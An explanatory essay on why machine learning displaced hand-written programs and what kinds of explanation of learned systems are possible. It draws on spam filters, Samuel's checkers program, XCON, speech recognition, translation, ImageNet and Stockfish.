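# Why machine learning replaced hand-written programs, and what that means for explaining learned systems

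## Written programs and learned programs

A computer program turns an input into an output by following instructions. In a hand-written program, a person chose the rules and wrote them down. To produce a learned program, an engineer gathers examples of inputs with their correct outputs, or sets up a reward for good results. The engineer then runs a procedure called training, which adjusts numbers called weights (or parameters) until the program's outputs fit the examples or earn the reward. Engineers use learned programs to recognise faces, transcribe speech and translate text, largely because, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told students in *What are neural networks?*, nobody knows what program to write for such a task.

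People who use a learned program, or are affected by its decisions, often want an explanation. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and a doctor wants to know why the software marked a scan as cancerous. Critics answer that if a short explanation existed, somebody could have used it to write the program by hand. This raises the question of whether anyone can explain a program learned for a task that programmers couldn't solve themselves. If a full explanation isn't possible, it also matters which more limited explanations are true and useful.

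### A spam filter built twice

A programmer might write a spam filter that consists of one rule, which marks a message as spam if it contains both "free" and "winner". Anyone can read this program, predict its output for any message and change it. Its features, the properties of the input that it computes and uses, are whether the message contains "free" and whether it contains "winner".

Simple rules like this can work surprisingly well. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months writing more rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they wrongly flagged more legitimate mail. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky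 and Martin (2025) trace the difficulty to the way features interact. For example, "love" in a review is a sign of praise unless "don't" comes just before it, and a programmer has to foresee every such combination.

The learned version looks for three words and has a weight for each: 1.2 for "free", 2.0 for "winner" and −1.8 for "meeting". It adds up the weights of the words that are present, adds a constant of −1.5, and converts the sum x into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1+e^−x), which always gives a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

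| Words in the message | Hand-written rule | Sum | Learned probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner | spam | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| free, meeting | not spam | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| winner | not spam | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| free, winner, meeting | spam | −0.1 | 0.48 |

If the learned filter discards every message that scores above 0.5, the two programs agree on "free winner" and "free meeting" and disagree on the other two messages. The learned filter can discard a message because of one word strongly associated with spam, but a word associated with legitimate mail can offset a word associated with spam.

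A learned program gets its numbers from examples, whereas people choose any numbers in a hand-written one. Some spam filters of Graham's day gave each suspicious word a score picked by hand, and he complained that nobody, including the developer, knew what the score meant. His own method was simpler than logistic regression, but it had the same advantage of getting its numbers from examples. He counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. From these counts he found that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which he had not thought of in six months of writing rules, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

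Training makes small corrections to the weights. Suppose the message "free winner" is labeled spam, so the correct output is 1. The filter's output is 0.85, so the error is about 0.15. For logistic regression, as Jurafsky and Martin show, the correction to each weight is the error times that weight's input times a step size called the learning rate. The input is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent, and the constant's input is always 1. With a learning rate of 1, "free" rises to about 1.35, "winner" to 2.15 and the constant to −1.35, while "meeting" stays at −1.8. The filter's output for the same message is now 0.90.

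The correction also raised "free meeting" from 0.11 to 0.14, because it shares a word and the constant with the message that prompted the change. An ordinary message about a free meeting would push those numbers back down. Training repeats such steps over thousands of examples, usually with a much smaller learning rate, until the total error stops falling.

People still write a learned program's architecture (which inputs there are and how the program combines them), its objective (what counts as error or reward) and its training code. In the filter above, a person also picked the three words. Training sets only the weights. The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn what those lines do. They argue that we understand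 the resulting weights much less deeply. The computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) observes in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* that with an ordinary program, you can usually find someone who knows, or once knew, why a line is there. No one can tell you why a weight has its value, and to find out you would have to go back through the whole of training.

### What a hidden layer adds

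A weighted sum of words cannot represent some patterns. Suppose that in one inbox, messages with "free" but not "meeting" are advertisements, messages with "meeting" but not "free" are junk invitations, and messages with both words are from colleagues asking whether you are free for a meeting. Messages with neither word are also legitimate. A filter adds a constant to the weights of the words present and marks the message as spam if the sum is above 0. The constant must be 0 or less, because a message with neither word is not spam. Each word's weight plus the constant must be above 0, so both weights must be positive. Adding the second weight therefore keeps the sum above 0, and the filter wrongly marks the colleagues' messages as spam. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute this pattern, which logicians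 call exclusive or.

The remedy is a hidden layer, a row of intermediate sums between the inputs and the output. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give a solution with two hidden units that fits the inbox exactly. One unit, the counter, adds up how many of the two words are present. The other, the pair detector, subtracts 1 from that count and replaces any negative result with 0, so it gives 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The output is the counter minus twice the pair detector, which is 0 for a message with neither word, 1 for a message with only one of them, and 2 − 2 = 0 for a message with both.

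The pair detector computes a feature that was not among the inputs. The textbook supplied the weights in this example. In practice, training sets all the weights, including those of the hidden layers, and the hidden units come to compute features that no person chose. A program of this kind is called a neural network, and a deep network is one with many layers.

A hidden layer makes even this small network harder to read. In the three-word filter, a reader can tell from the weight of 2.0 on "winner" alone that the word multiplies the odds of spam by e^2, or about 7.4, in any message. In the network with a hidden layer, adding the word "free" raises the output by 1 if "meeting" is absent and lowers it by 1 if "meeting" is present. No single weight gives this effect, so a reader has to trace "free" through both the counter and the pair detector and see how they combine.

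Two paths are manageable, but Petricek notes that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, a million paths can connect one input to one output. Units that cut off negative values block some of these paths, and which ones they block depends on the input values.

Anyone with a learned program's file can look up every weight. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers put all 124,098 trained weights of a small image classifier into a prompt and asked a language model to describe the pictures the classifier was trained on. The classifier sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into six classes. A person reading one weight a second would finish in about 34 hours and know every number, but probably not much about why the classifier gives a picture its label.

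### What "explain" can mean

Whether a program counts as explained depends on what the person asking wanted to know. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2018) found that researchers used "interpretable" for several distinct properties, often without saying which, and he distinguished four of them.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. The three-word filter easily passes this test. Lipton argues that simulatability depends on a program's size, whatever its type, so an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A hand-written program of a million lines therefore fails the test.

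Decomposability means that each part of a model has its own meaning, as the weight on "winner" does. Lipton warns that a weight's meaning depends on the model's other features, even in a simple sum. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Simple sums also tend to match the accuracy of deep networks only when engineers give them heavily processed features, which are themselves hard to interpret.

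Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training method. For logistic regression, it has been proved that the error has a single lowest point and that training will find it. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee. The term is no longer always used this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which describes the finished program and arguably holds for any network whose weights are public. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, orders the three properties so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong under Lipton's definitions, because anyone can work through the free-and-meeting network by hand, yet there is no guarantee that training would have found its weights.

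Lipton's remaining sense is the post hoc explanation, an account given after the fact that need not describe the mechanism. It might be a sentence, a picture with the influential pixels highlighted, or a set of similar cases ("this tumour resembles these"). People explain their own decisions this way, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Post hoc methods work on programs that nobody can read and don't make those programs less accurate, but the explanations can be plausible and false. Lipton describes researchers who trained a second model to put a game-playing program's strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. That training did not require the words to match what the program computes.

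The distinction between executable and partial explanations matters more for the critics' argument. An executable explanation is precise enough to run in place of the thing it explains. The spam filter's formula and four numbers are an executable explanation, because a person could use them to sort the mail with a pencil. A partial explanation answers one question, or covers some of the behaviour, without replacing the program. An example is "The filter caught this message because of the word 'winner'; with 'free' alone the probability would have been 0.43." This is true, and it is what the sender would want to know, but nobody could filter an inbox with it.

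Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that aims at the executable kind, or close to it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In practice, researchers look for the features that hidden units compute and for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that carry out a given task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers want to test and modify these circuits as well as reconstruct them. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so it is unsettled how complete one has to be. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that most current work provides only partial explanations.

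The same survey repeats a comparison by the researcher Chris Olah, who likened explaining a trained network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which a machine has translated from readable, human-written code into bare instructions. The comparison is helpful but a little optimistic, because a trained network has no readable original. People wrote only the code that trained it.

A neural network can be easier to explain when its weights were written from a design. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes language models writing the weights of game-playing networks directly, with no training. OpenAI's model Astra wrote a network that played Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Other copies of Astra and other models were then given the weights and asked for equivalent Python code, without being allowed to run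 the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not yet write a strong Breakout network itself, produced code that matched Astra's network in every game state, and so recovered an executable explanation from the weights alone. But Astra had set only 4% of the weights, most of them to large values, apparently by working out a strategy and then encoding it. In a network that learned the game by training on rewards, nearly all of the weights were set, with a median size of 0.08.

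Lillicrap and Kording suggested that if researchers found a compact language for describing how trained networks work, people could use it to write by hand, without training, networks that recognise images or play Go.

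## Tasks on which hand-written programs were given up

Programmers spent decades trying to write by hand the programs that training now produces. Learned programs eventually outperformed hand-written ones on many tasks, but it is often hard to tell by how much, because in several well-known comparisons the weaker program was also partly learned.

### Checkers

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). He wrote most of it by hand. The program listed the legal moves and looked at least three moves ahead, continuing up to a limit of 20 moves along any line where a capture was pending. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

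The score was a weighted sum, as in the three-word spam filter. Its terms measured features of the board, such as control of the centre or gaps between pieces. Samuel wrote a list of 38 terms, and the program chose which 16 to use at a time and how much weight to give each one. Samuel fixed one more term himself, the advantage in pieces, and made a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had no positions labelled good or bad, so it learned from its own look-ahead. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the terms in its scoring formula that had favoured the position needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program tracked how often each term matched the direction of the correction and set the weights from these correlations.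 When a term had shown the weakest correlation eight times, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

For practice, the program played a second copy of itself, which kept its weights fixed during each game and took over the learner's weights when the learner won. In the first seven of 28 test games, the learner played extremely poorly. After about 20 games, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching better-than-average play. But learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made several changes, including bringing in new terms a quarter as often. In the next 28 games the learner won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. He warned that the two sets of results weren't strictly comparable. They also don't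 show whether learned weights were better than hand-picked ones, because the opponent was a copy of the same learner.

After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program had detected that many terms had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting weaknesses as strengths or the reverse.

Choosing the features was harder than setting their weights. Samuel couldn't program some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, because he couldn't define them. He found other useful features more or less by accident, including a measure of how widely the pieces were spread around one diagonal of the board. Combining his 27 simple features in pairs would have given 1,404 more, so the program could only try a small fraction of the combinations at once. He wanted the program to invent its own features, but nobody had a satisfactory way to make it do this.

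In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with a method based on tables, which he thought much superior. The program still couldn't outplay checkers masters. Chinook, which became world champion in 1994, used an evaluation that Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had tuned by hand. In 2001 the team reported that Chinook could play about as well with weights produced by training as with the hand-tuned ones, which had taken years to tune.

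### XCON and the cost of rules

An expert system is a program made of if-then rules that programmers collect from specialists. One of the best known, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical computer system had about 90 components, and customers often ordered parts that wouldn't work together or left out essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors corrected the orders by hand. *R1 And Beyond* reports that DEC had tried many times to automate the job and failed.

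John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON's first version and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

But the number of rules kept growing. Polit reports about 1,000 when DEC's own engineers took over the system, roughly a year after delivery, and 2,500 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200, about half of which changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

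Engineers called one part of this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Somebody had to get each rule from a specialist and put it in a form the program could use. At DEC, the product knowledge became too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and had maintainers specialise. Polit, who worked at DEC, describes training maintainers through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, and says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

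DEC wrote XCON's successor in a new rule language designed to be easier to maintain. The telephone company AT&T also stuck with hand-written knowledge when it built PROSE, a similar program for its switching and transmission equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, say that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They replaced if-then rules with descriptions of each product and its limits, and the software flagged many contradictions automatically. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification for one product usually took 7 to 14 days to reach the factory. PROSE could produce a valid order at the push of a button.

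So XCON is good evidence that large sets of rules take a lot of work to maintain, though coding agents may now reduce that work, but no learned program outperformed it. The task also suited rules unusually well. In one of AT&T's products, two kinds of circuit pack shared a shelf with seven slots, so PROSE had a rule that the two kinds could total at most seven. Engineers know such a rule as soon as they design the shelf. A program could not learn it until there were examples to train on, and each new product would make some of the old examples wrong.

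### Speech

IBM showed a machine that recognised isolated spoken digits at the 1964 World's Fair, and in early 1972 it set up a research group to work on recognising continuous speech. Jelinek, who went on to lead the work, recalls that senior management thought the group would need linguists' help (Jelinek, 2009). Linguists could write down how words are pronounced, how sounds change next to other sounds, and which sequences of words are grammatical. But speakers vary and recordings are noisy, so several sentences usually fit the same sounds, and a recogniser has to pick the one the speaker most likely said.

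The IBM group treated this as a problem in probability. For each candidate sentence, the recogniser multiplies the probability that someone saying the sentence would produce these sounds by the probability that someone would say the sentence at all. It then picks the sentence with the largest product. Suppose the sounds fit "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.005, but people say "recognise speech" 20 times as often. The product for "recognise speech" is then about 17 times as large, so the recogniser picks it.

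Both numbers can come from data. The program can get the first by training on recordings with transcripts. It can get the second by counting how often each word follows the two words before it in a large body of text, which requires no concept of a noun or a verb.

Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* credits Jelinek's team with inventing and popularising many of the key methods of speech recognition. He is famous for saying, in a 1988 talk, that the system's performance improved whenever he fired a linguist. He later titled a lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", partly to correct the impression that he disliked them. The joke about firing linguists doesn't measure how much better statistical methods worked than hand-written rules, though it is often repeated as if it were a result.

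Later, around 2012, neural networks took over the part of the recogniser that matches sounds to pieces of words. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, gives the percentage of words that the recogniser got wrong with these networks and with Gaussian mixture models, which describe each speech sound as a blend of bell curves.

| Task | Training data for the neural network | Neural network | Gaussian mixture |
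|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Microsoft) | 309 hours | 18.5% | 27.4% with the same data; 18.6% with 2,000 hours |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 hours | 17.5% | 18.8% with the same data |
| Voice search (Google) | 5,870 hours | 12.3% | 16.0% with far more data |

The Gaussian mixtures also got their numbers from training, so the table compares an old learned method with a new one. On telephone conversations, the neural network made about a third fewer errors when both were trained on the same data, but the older method almost matched it when trained on more than six times as much. People still designed the first stage of the recogniser, which turned the sound wave into a list of numbers about every 10 milliseconds.

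The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had thought about accurate recognition of connected speech in the 1980s. When it arrived, he admitted that he had never expected to see it. StatsChat (2016), a statistics blog, quoted him in a post about a new system for transcribing conversations and described the system as "computing and statistics, not linguistics".

### Translation

Statistical methods spread from speech to other work on language in the 1990s. Kenneth Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) describes the field as swinging between theory-driven and data-driven work every couple of decades, and tentatively suggests a return to theory in the 2010s. Instead, the field turned to neural networks, which relied even more heavily on data.

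Large hand-written translation systems, such as Systran, which dates from the 1960s, combined dictionaries with rules for analysing a sentence in one language and rebuilding it in another. Around 1990, researchers from IBM's speech group applied their speech recognition approach to translation. They treated a French sentence as a distorted version of an English one, and estimated the probabilities they needed from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. In US government tests in the early 1990s, judges found the IBM system's English more fluent than Systran's but less faithful to the original.

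By 2005 the gap looked much larger. In an Arabic-to-English test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 on a measure called BLEU, and Systran scored 0.11. This time the lower-scoring system was hand-written, but BLEU exaggerated the difference. It counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with human translations. Developers could tune a statistical system to raise that count, while a rule-based system loses points for a correct translation that uses different words from the human ones.

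Google used Systran's software for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system, and it began moving to neural networks in 2016. Its researchers reported that the neural system reduced errors by an average of 60% on several major language pairs, according to people who rated translations of simple, isolated sentences. Jeff Dean, one of Google's senior engineers, later said that about 500 lines of neural network code had replaced about 500,000 lines. The replaced code belonged to the statistical system and largely built and searched tables of phrases learned from translated text, so Dean's comparison is not between a learned system and hand-written translation rules. His 500 lines also leave out the software library that runs the network and the network's weights.

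### Recognising objects in pictures

Hinton and colleagues explain that taking a weighted sum of the pixels in a handwritten digit amounts to using one fixed template for each digit, and people write digits in too many ways for one template to fit them all. A program has to work with the parts that make up digits, and it is hard to say what those parts are.

For photographs, researchers spent years designing such features. One widely used method, SIFT, divided a small patch of the picture into a grid and recorded which way the brightness changed in each cell, producing 128 numbers per patch. Researchers chose this calculation because it gives similar numbers when an object moves or the light changes. The recognition program then summarised the numbers from thousands of patches and passed the result to a classifier, whose weights came from training.

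ImageNet, an annual contest, tested these methods on photographs of 1,000 types of object, with about 1.3 million pictures for training. A program missed a picture if none of its five guesses was right. Hinton and colleagues reported that the best system of 2010 missed 25%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered neural networks that learned their own features directly from the pixels. Their winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks and missed 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network missed about 18%.

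The runner-up was a learned program that used hand-designed features. Researchers had long since stopped trying to do the whole task with hand-written rules, so nobody in the contest had written a list of rules for recognising a leopard. After 2012, people also gave up designing the features by hand, the job that had troubled Samuel.

### Chess and the weather

The chess program Stockfish kept a hand-written evaluation until much more recently. Like the checkers program, Stockfish looked ahead and then scored the positions it reached. Volunteers wrote the scoring terms, which covered features such as pawn structure and king safety, and tested changes over thousands of games. They also tuned many of the numbers automatically, so even this evaluation wasn't entirely hand-written.

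In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network. Each of its roughly 41,000 yes-or-no inputs indicated whether a certain piece stood on a certain square while the player's king stood on another. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program could update the network's first layer quickly instead of recalculating it, and could still examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. The developers announced that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation, and version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first without it.

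Stockfish's first network learned to predict the scores that the program got by searching ahead from millions of positions with the old hand-written evaluation. Searching ahead makes a score more accurate than the evaluation is on its own, so the network could become more accurate than the evaluation it replaced. Samuel had relied on the same idea. Stockfish's search is still hand-written.

Weather forecasting has only partly moved away from hand-written programs. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing daily forecasts from a neural network, the AIFS. Its established model is a hand-written program that calculates the movement of air, heat and moisture from the equations of physics. The centre reported that the AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20%, but it runs both. The network was trained on decades of past weather that the centre had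 reconstructed with its physics-based model, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physics-based system helps to produce.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The computer scientist Rich Sutton generalized from cases like these in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a task into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stops, and general methods that improve as computers get faster eventually do better. He named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision. He advised researchers to build programs that can discover things for themselves instead of building in what people already know.

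The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved their knowledge to a different place. The networks that won at ImageNet are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A researcher chose that design because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. People had also labelled the training pictures.

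Sutton had anticipated part of this. He wrote that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which he regarded as very little compared with the elaborate features that came before. The two men agree on most of the facts but differ over whether such a design counts as knowledge of the task. One way to decide is to remove it, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues came close to doing so in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), using a network with much less built-in knowledge of pictures. The network did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but matched or beat the best of them after training on about 300 million. So the built-in knowledge was useful, but enough data could replace it, much as Sutton would predict, although few tasks have that many examples.

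The choice of objective is harder to replace with data. Samuel let his program change the sign of every term except the advantage in pieces, which he fixed because it defined the program's goal. He wrote that if that sign were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning could only make it better at losing them.

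## Five reasons a program could not be written by hand

Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard to write a program that recognises an object from a new angle, in new lighting and among clutter. The first is that nobody knows how the brain does it. The second is that even if someone had a good idea of how to do it, the program "might be horrendously complicated". Either reason can hold without the other, though people often confuse them. Someone may be unable to describe a skill that turns out to be simple, and a tax code can run to thousands of pages even though a tax lawyer can explain any rule in it.

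Their slides also discuss detecting credit card fraud. There may be no rule that is both simple and reliable, so the program has to combine a very large number of weak rules. It also has to keep changing as fraud does. They add that large amounts of computation now cost less than paying someone to write a program for one task.

De Freitas, in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course at Oxford, lists five situations that call for machine learning:

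- Human expertise is absent, as in navigating on Mars.
- People have the expertise but can't explain it, as in speech and vision.
- The solution changes with time, as in temperature control.
- The solution has to suit particular cases, as in recognising one person's fingerprint.
- The problem is too vast for human reasoning, as in ranking web pages.

The first four reasons closely match an earlier list in Alpaydın's *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2010). Alpaydın adds that nobody needs machine learning to calculate a payroll. This is because people made up the payroll rules.

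De Freitas leaves out cost, and his "too vast" is different from Hinton's "complicated", because a task can be far too big for a person to carry out and still have a short program. Google's original method for ranking web pages, PageRank, gives a page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it. People wrote that rule by hand as one equation, and a computer applies it to billions of links. Programmers can also write programs for tasks in which no one has expertise. Engineers wrote navigation software for NASA's Mars rovers by hand, using the geometry of slopes, rocks and wheels.

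A program might not be written by hand for five reasons: people can do the task but can't say how, the program is long, nobody has found the short program, the task changes, or training costs less than writing rules. This list sorts the reasons by whether they imply that the program has to be long, because that matters most to someone who wants an explanation.

### People can do the task but cannot say how

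The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he observed that a cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she does it. Similarly, you can recognise an acquaintance at a glance, but any description you give would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time asked witnesses to choose from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even then the composite picture was only one clue among others. According to Communications of the ACM, people have often taken Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to sum up the main obstacle for early AI, especially in perception.

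But tacit knowledge can have a short description. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when they saw those syllables, but couldn't identify them when asked. The experimenters could have stated the whole rule by listing the syllables they had chosen. The finding was controversial, but Polanyi (1966) reports in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that its main critic, the psychologist Eriksen, confirmed it in 1960.

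Polanyi even gives a rule for balancing a bicycle. A rider tipping to one side should steer to that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, derives nearly the same rule from the forces on the bicycle: R = v²/(g sin A), where R is the radius, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and A the angle of tilt. At 5 metres a second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7. The rider's steering can't fully explain balance, though. *The stability of the bicycle*, in Physics Today, points out that a riderless bicycle stays up for about 20 seconds after a push, compared with 2 seconds when it isn't moving.

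Polanyi thought learning this formula wouldn't help anyone ride. But a program could measure the tilt and speed a hundred times a second and steer accordingly. His argument is about what a person can do with a written rule, so it doesn't rule out a written rule that would be enough for a machine.

Researchers have also proposed a short rule for catching a ball, which is to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizontal grows at a constant rate. A fielder who follows this rule never has to work out where the ball will land. To see why it works, ignore air resistance and suppose the ball leaves the ground with horizontal speed u and lands after T seconds. After t seconds its height is gt(T−t)/2 and its remaining horizontal distance is u(T−t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent is the height divided by that distance, or gt/(2u), which grows at a constant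 rate. If the growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front.

Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, call this the dominant account of how fielders run to a ball coming straight towards them, but they found that people don't use it to judge whether they can reach a ball. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* lists several competing rules and a model that treats catching as continuous correction under uncertainty, so nobody is sure what fielders do. A programmer only needs a rule that works, though, and Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, reports that engineers have built a related rule of thumb into rockets.

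The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went much further and said that computers could never drive cars, according to Lowney (2026) in *Rise of the Machine*. His reason was that driving depends on skills nobody could set out as the explicit instructions computers require, not that it is too complex. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* also attributes to him the view that machine learning could not produce expert behaviour. Lowney adds that another critic, Collins, ruled out driving in traffic because he regarded it as social knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Their learned programs are explicit instructions, since a computer carries out every multiplication by every weight. Explicit instructions are therefore enough for much of driving, although no driver could have dictated them.

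If people can't explain how they do something, programmers can't copy their method but can try others. Chess masters can't fully explain how they choose a move, but programmers still wrote strong chess programs. When the other methods fail too, there must be a further obstacle, and the fact that the knowledge is tacit doesn't show whether that obstacle is the program's length.

### The program is long

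A weak rule for detecting fraud might be "the shop is abroad" or "the customer has never bought anything here before". Each is only a little better than tossing a coin, but a program can combine many of them by majority vote. Suppose each rule is right 60% of the time, whether or not the others are. With three rules, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation works with more rules.

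| Rules voting | Majority is right | Changing one rule's vote changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% of the time |
| 3 | 65% | 48% |
| 11 | 75% | 20% |
| 101 | 98% | 1% |

A majority vote of 101 poor rules is very accurate, but no single rule accounts for the decision. It takes 51 votes to guarantee a result, and one vote matters only when the other 100 are tied. If a bank uses such a vote to block a customer's card, "because the shop was abroad" is almost never a true explanation, since the bank would usually have blocked the card without that rule's vote.

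Real rules are correlated, which reduces the gain from combining them. A rule about foreign shops and a rule about foreign currencies nearly always agree. Suppose that on half of all transactions every rule gives the same vote, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half the rules vote independently. Each rule is still right 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 rules is right only about 79% of the time, and adding more rules could never raise that above 80%. Correlation can also make the explanation shorter. If 99 rules fell into 11 groups of nine that always voted together, a list of 11 rules would give the same results.

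A program can also be long because of exceptions. To form the past tense of an English verb, you add "-ed", unless the verb is one of roughly 200 irregular ones. "Went" doesn't follow from "go" by any rule, so the program has to list it. A complete explanation includes the whole list, but the explanation for any one verb is short, because the verb either follows the rule or is on the list. With voting rules, even a single decision may need a long explanation.

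Only this reason, of the five, implies that a complete explanation must be long. An executable explanation of a program that detects fraud is itself a program that detects fraud, so if every such program is long, every executable explanation is also long.

The implication depends on the word "every". A bank that has written 5,000 rules has shown that one long program works, but a shorter one may exist. Hinton and colleagues say only that there "may not be" simple and reliable rules. Nilsson (1998) writes in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that a task may involve more knowledge than people would want to write down. That might be because no shorter version exists, or because nobody has noticed what the pieces of knowledge have in common.

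### Nobody has found the short program

A short rule can exist before anyone has found it. In 1600 astronomers predicted the positions of the planets using models that combined many circles. If computers had existed, a program trained on Tycho Brahe's records of Mars would have been useful, and a critic could have argued that if there were a short rule, somebody would already have written it down. Johannes Kepler published one in 1609. Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the line from the sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

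In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David distinguish tasks that people perform but can't explain from tasks beyond human capabilities. The second group includes analyzing astronomical data, medical archives and genomic data, which contain too much information for people to make sense of. Nilsson similarly suggests that large piles of data may hide important relationships. Some of these relationships could be as short as Kepler's laws and others could need thousands of terms, and we can't tell which from the amount of data.

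A long, failed search for a short program is some evidence that none exists, but it may be weak. A 100-bit program is only as long as about 12 characters of text, yet there are about 10^30 of them, far too many to try. People have to rely on good ideas instead, and Polanyi argued that no rules can account for how scientists find them.

Even when this reason applies, someone could still find a short explanation after training, as researchers did for a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. But a short program that does the task may not describe how a particular network does it. A network trained on Brahe's records might have predicted Mars accurately using hundreds of small corrections and nothing resembling an ellipse. Kepler's laws would then explain the planet's motion without explaining how the network predicts it.

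### The task changes or differs between users

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a hand-written program stays the same after installation, whereas a learned one can adapt to spammers' new wording or its user's handwriting. Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) gives the example of a newsreader that learns what its user likes to read. Nilsson adds that people would have to keep redesigning a fixed program because vocabulary changes and new events keep happening.

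A program that no one could write in advance may still be short. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up and how warm they like it might store just two numbers, and a complete explanation of it would be "it heats the house to 20 degrees from 6:45". Its maker could easily have written that program for any one household, but not for all of them in advance.

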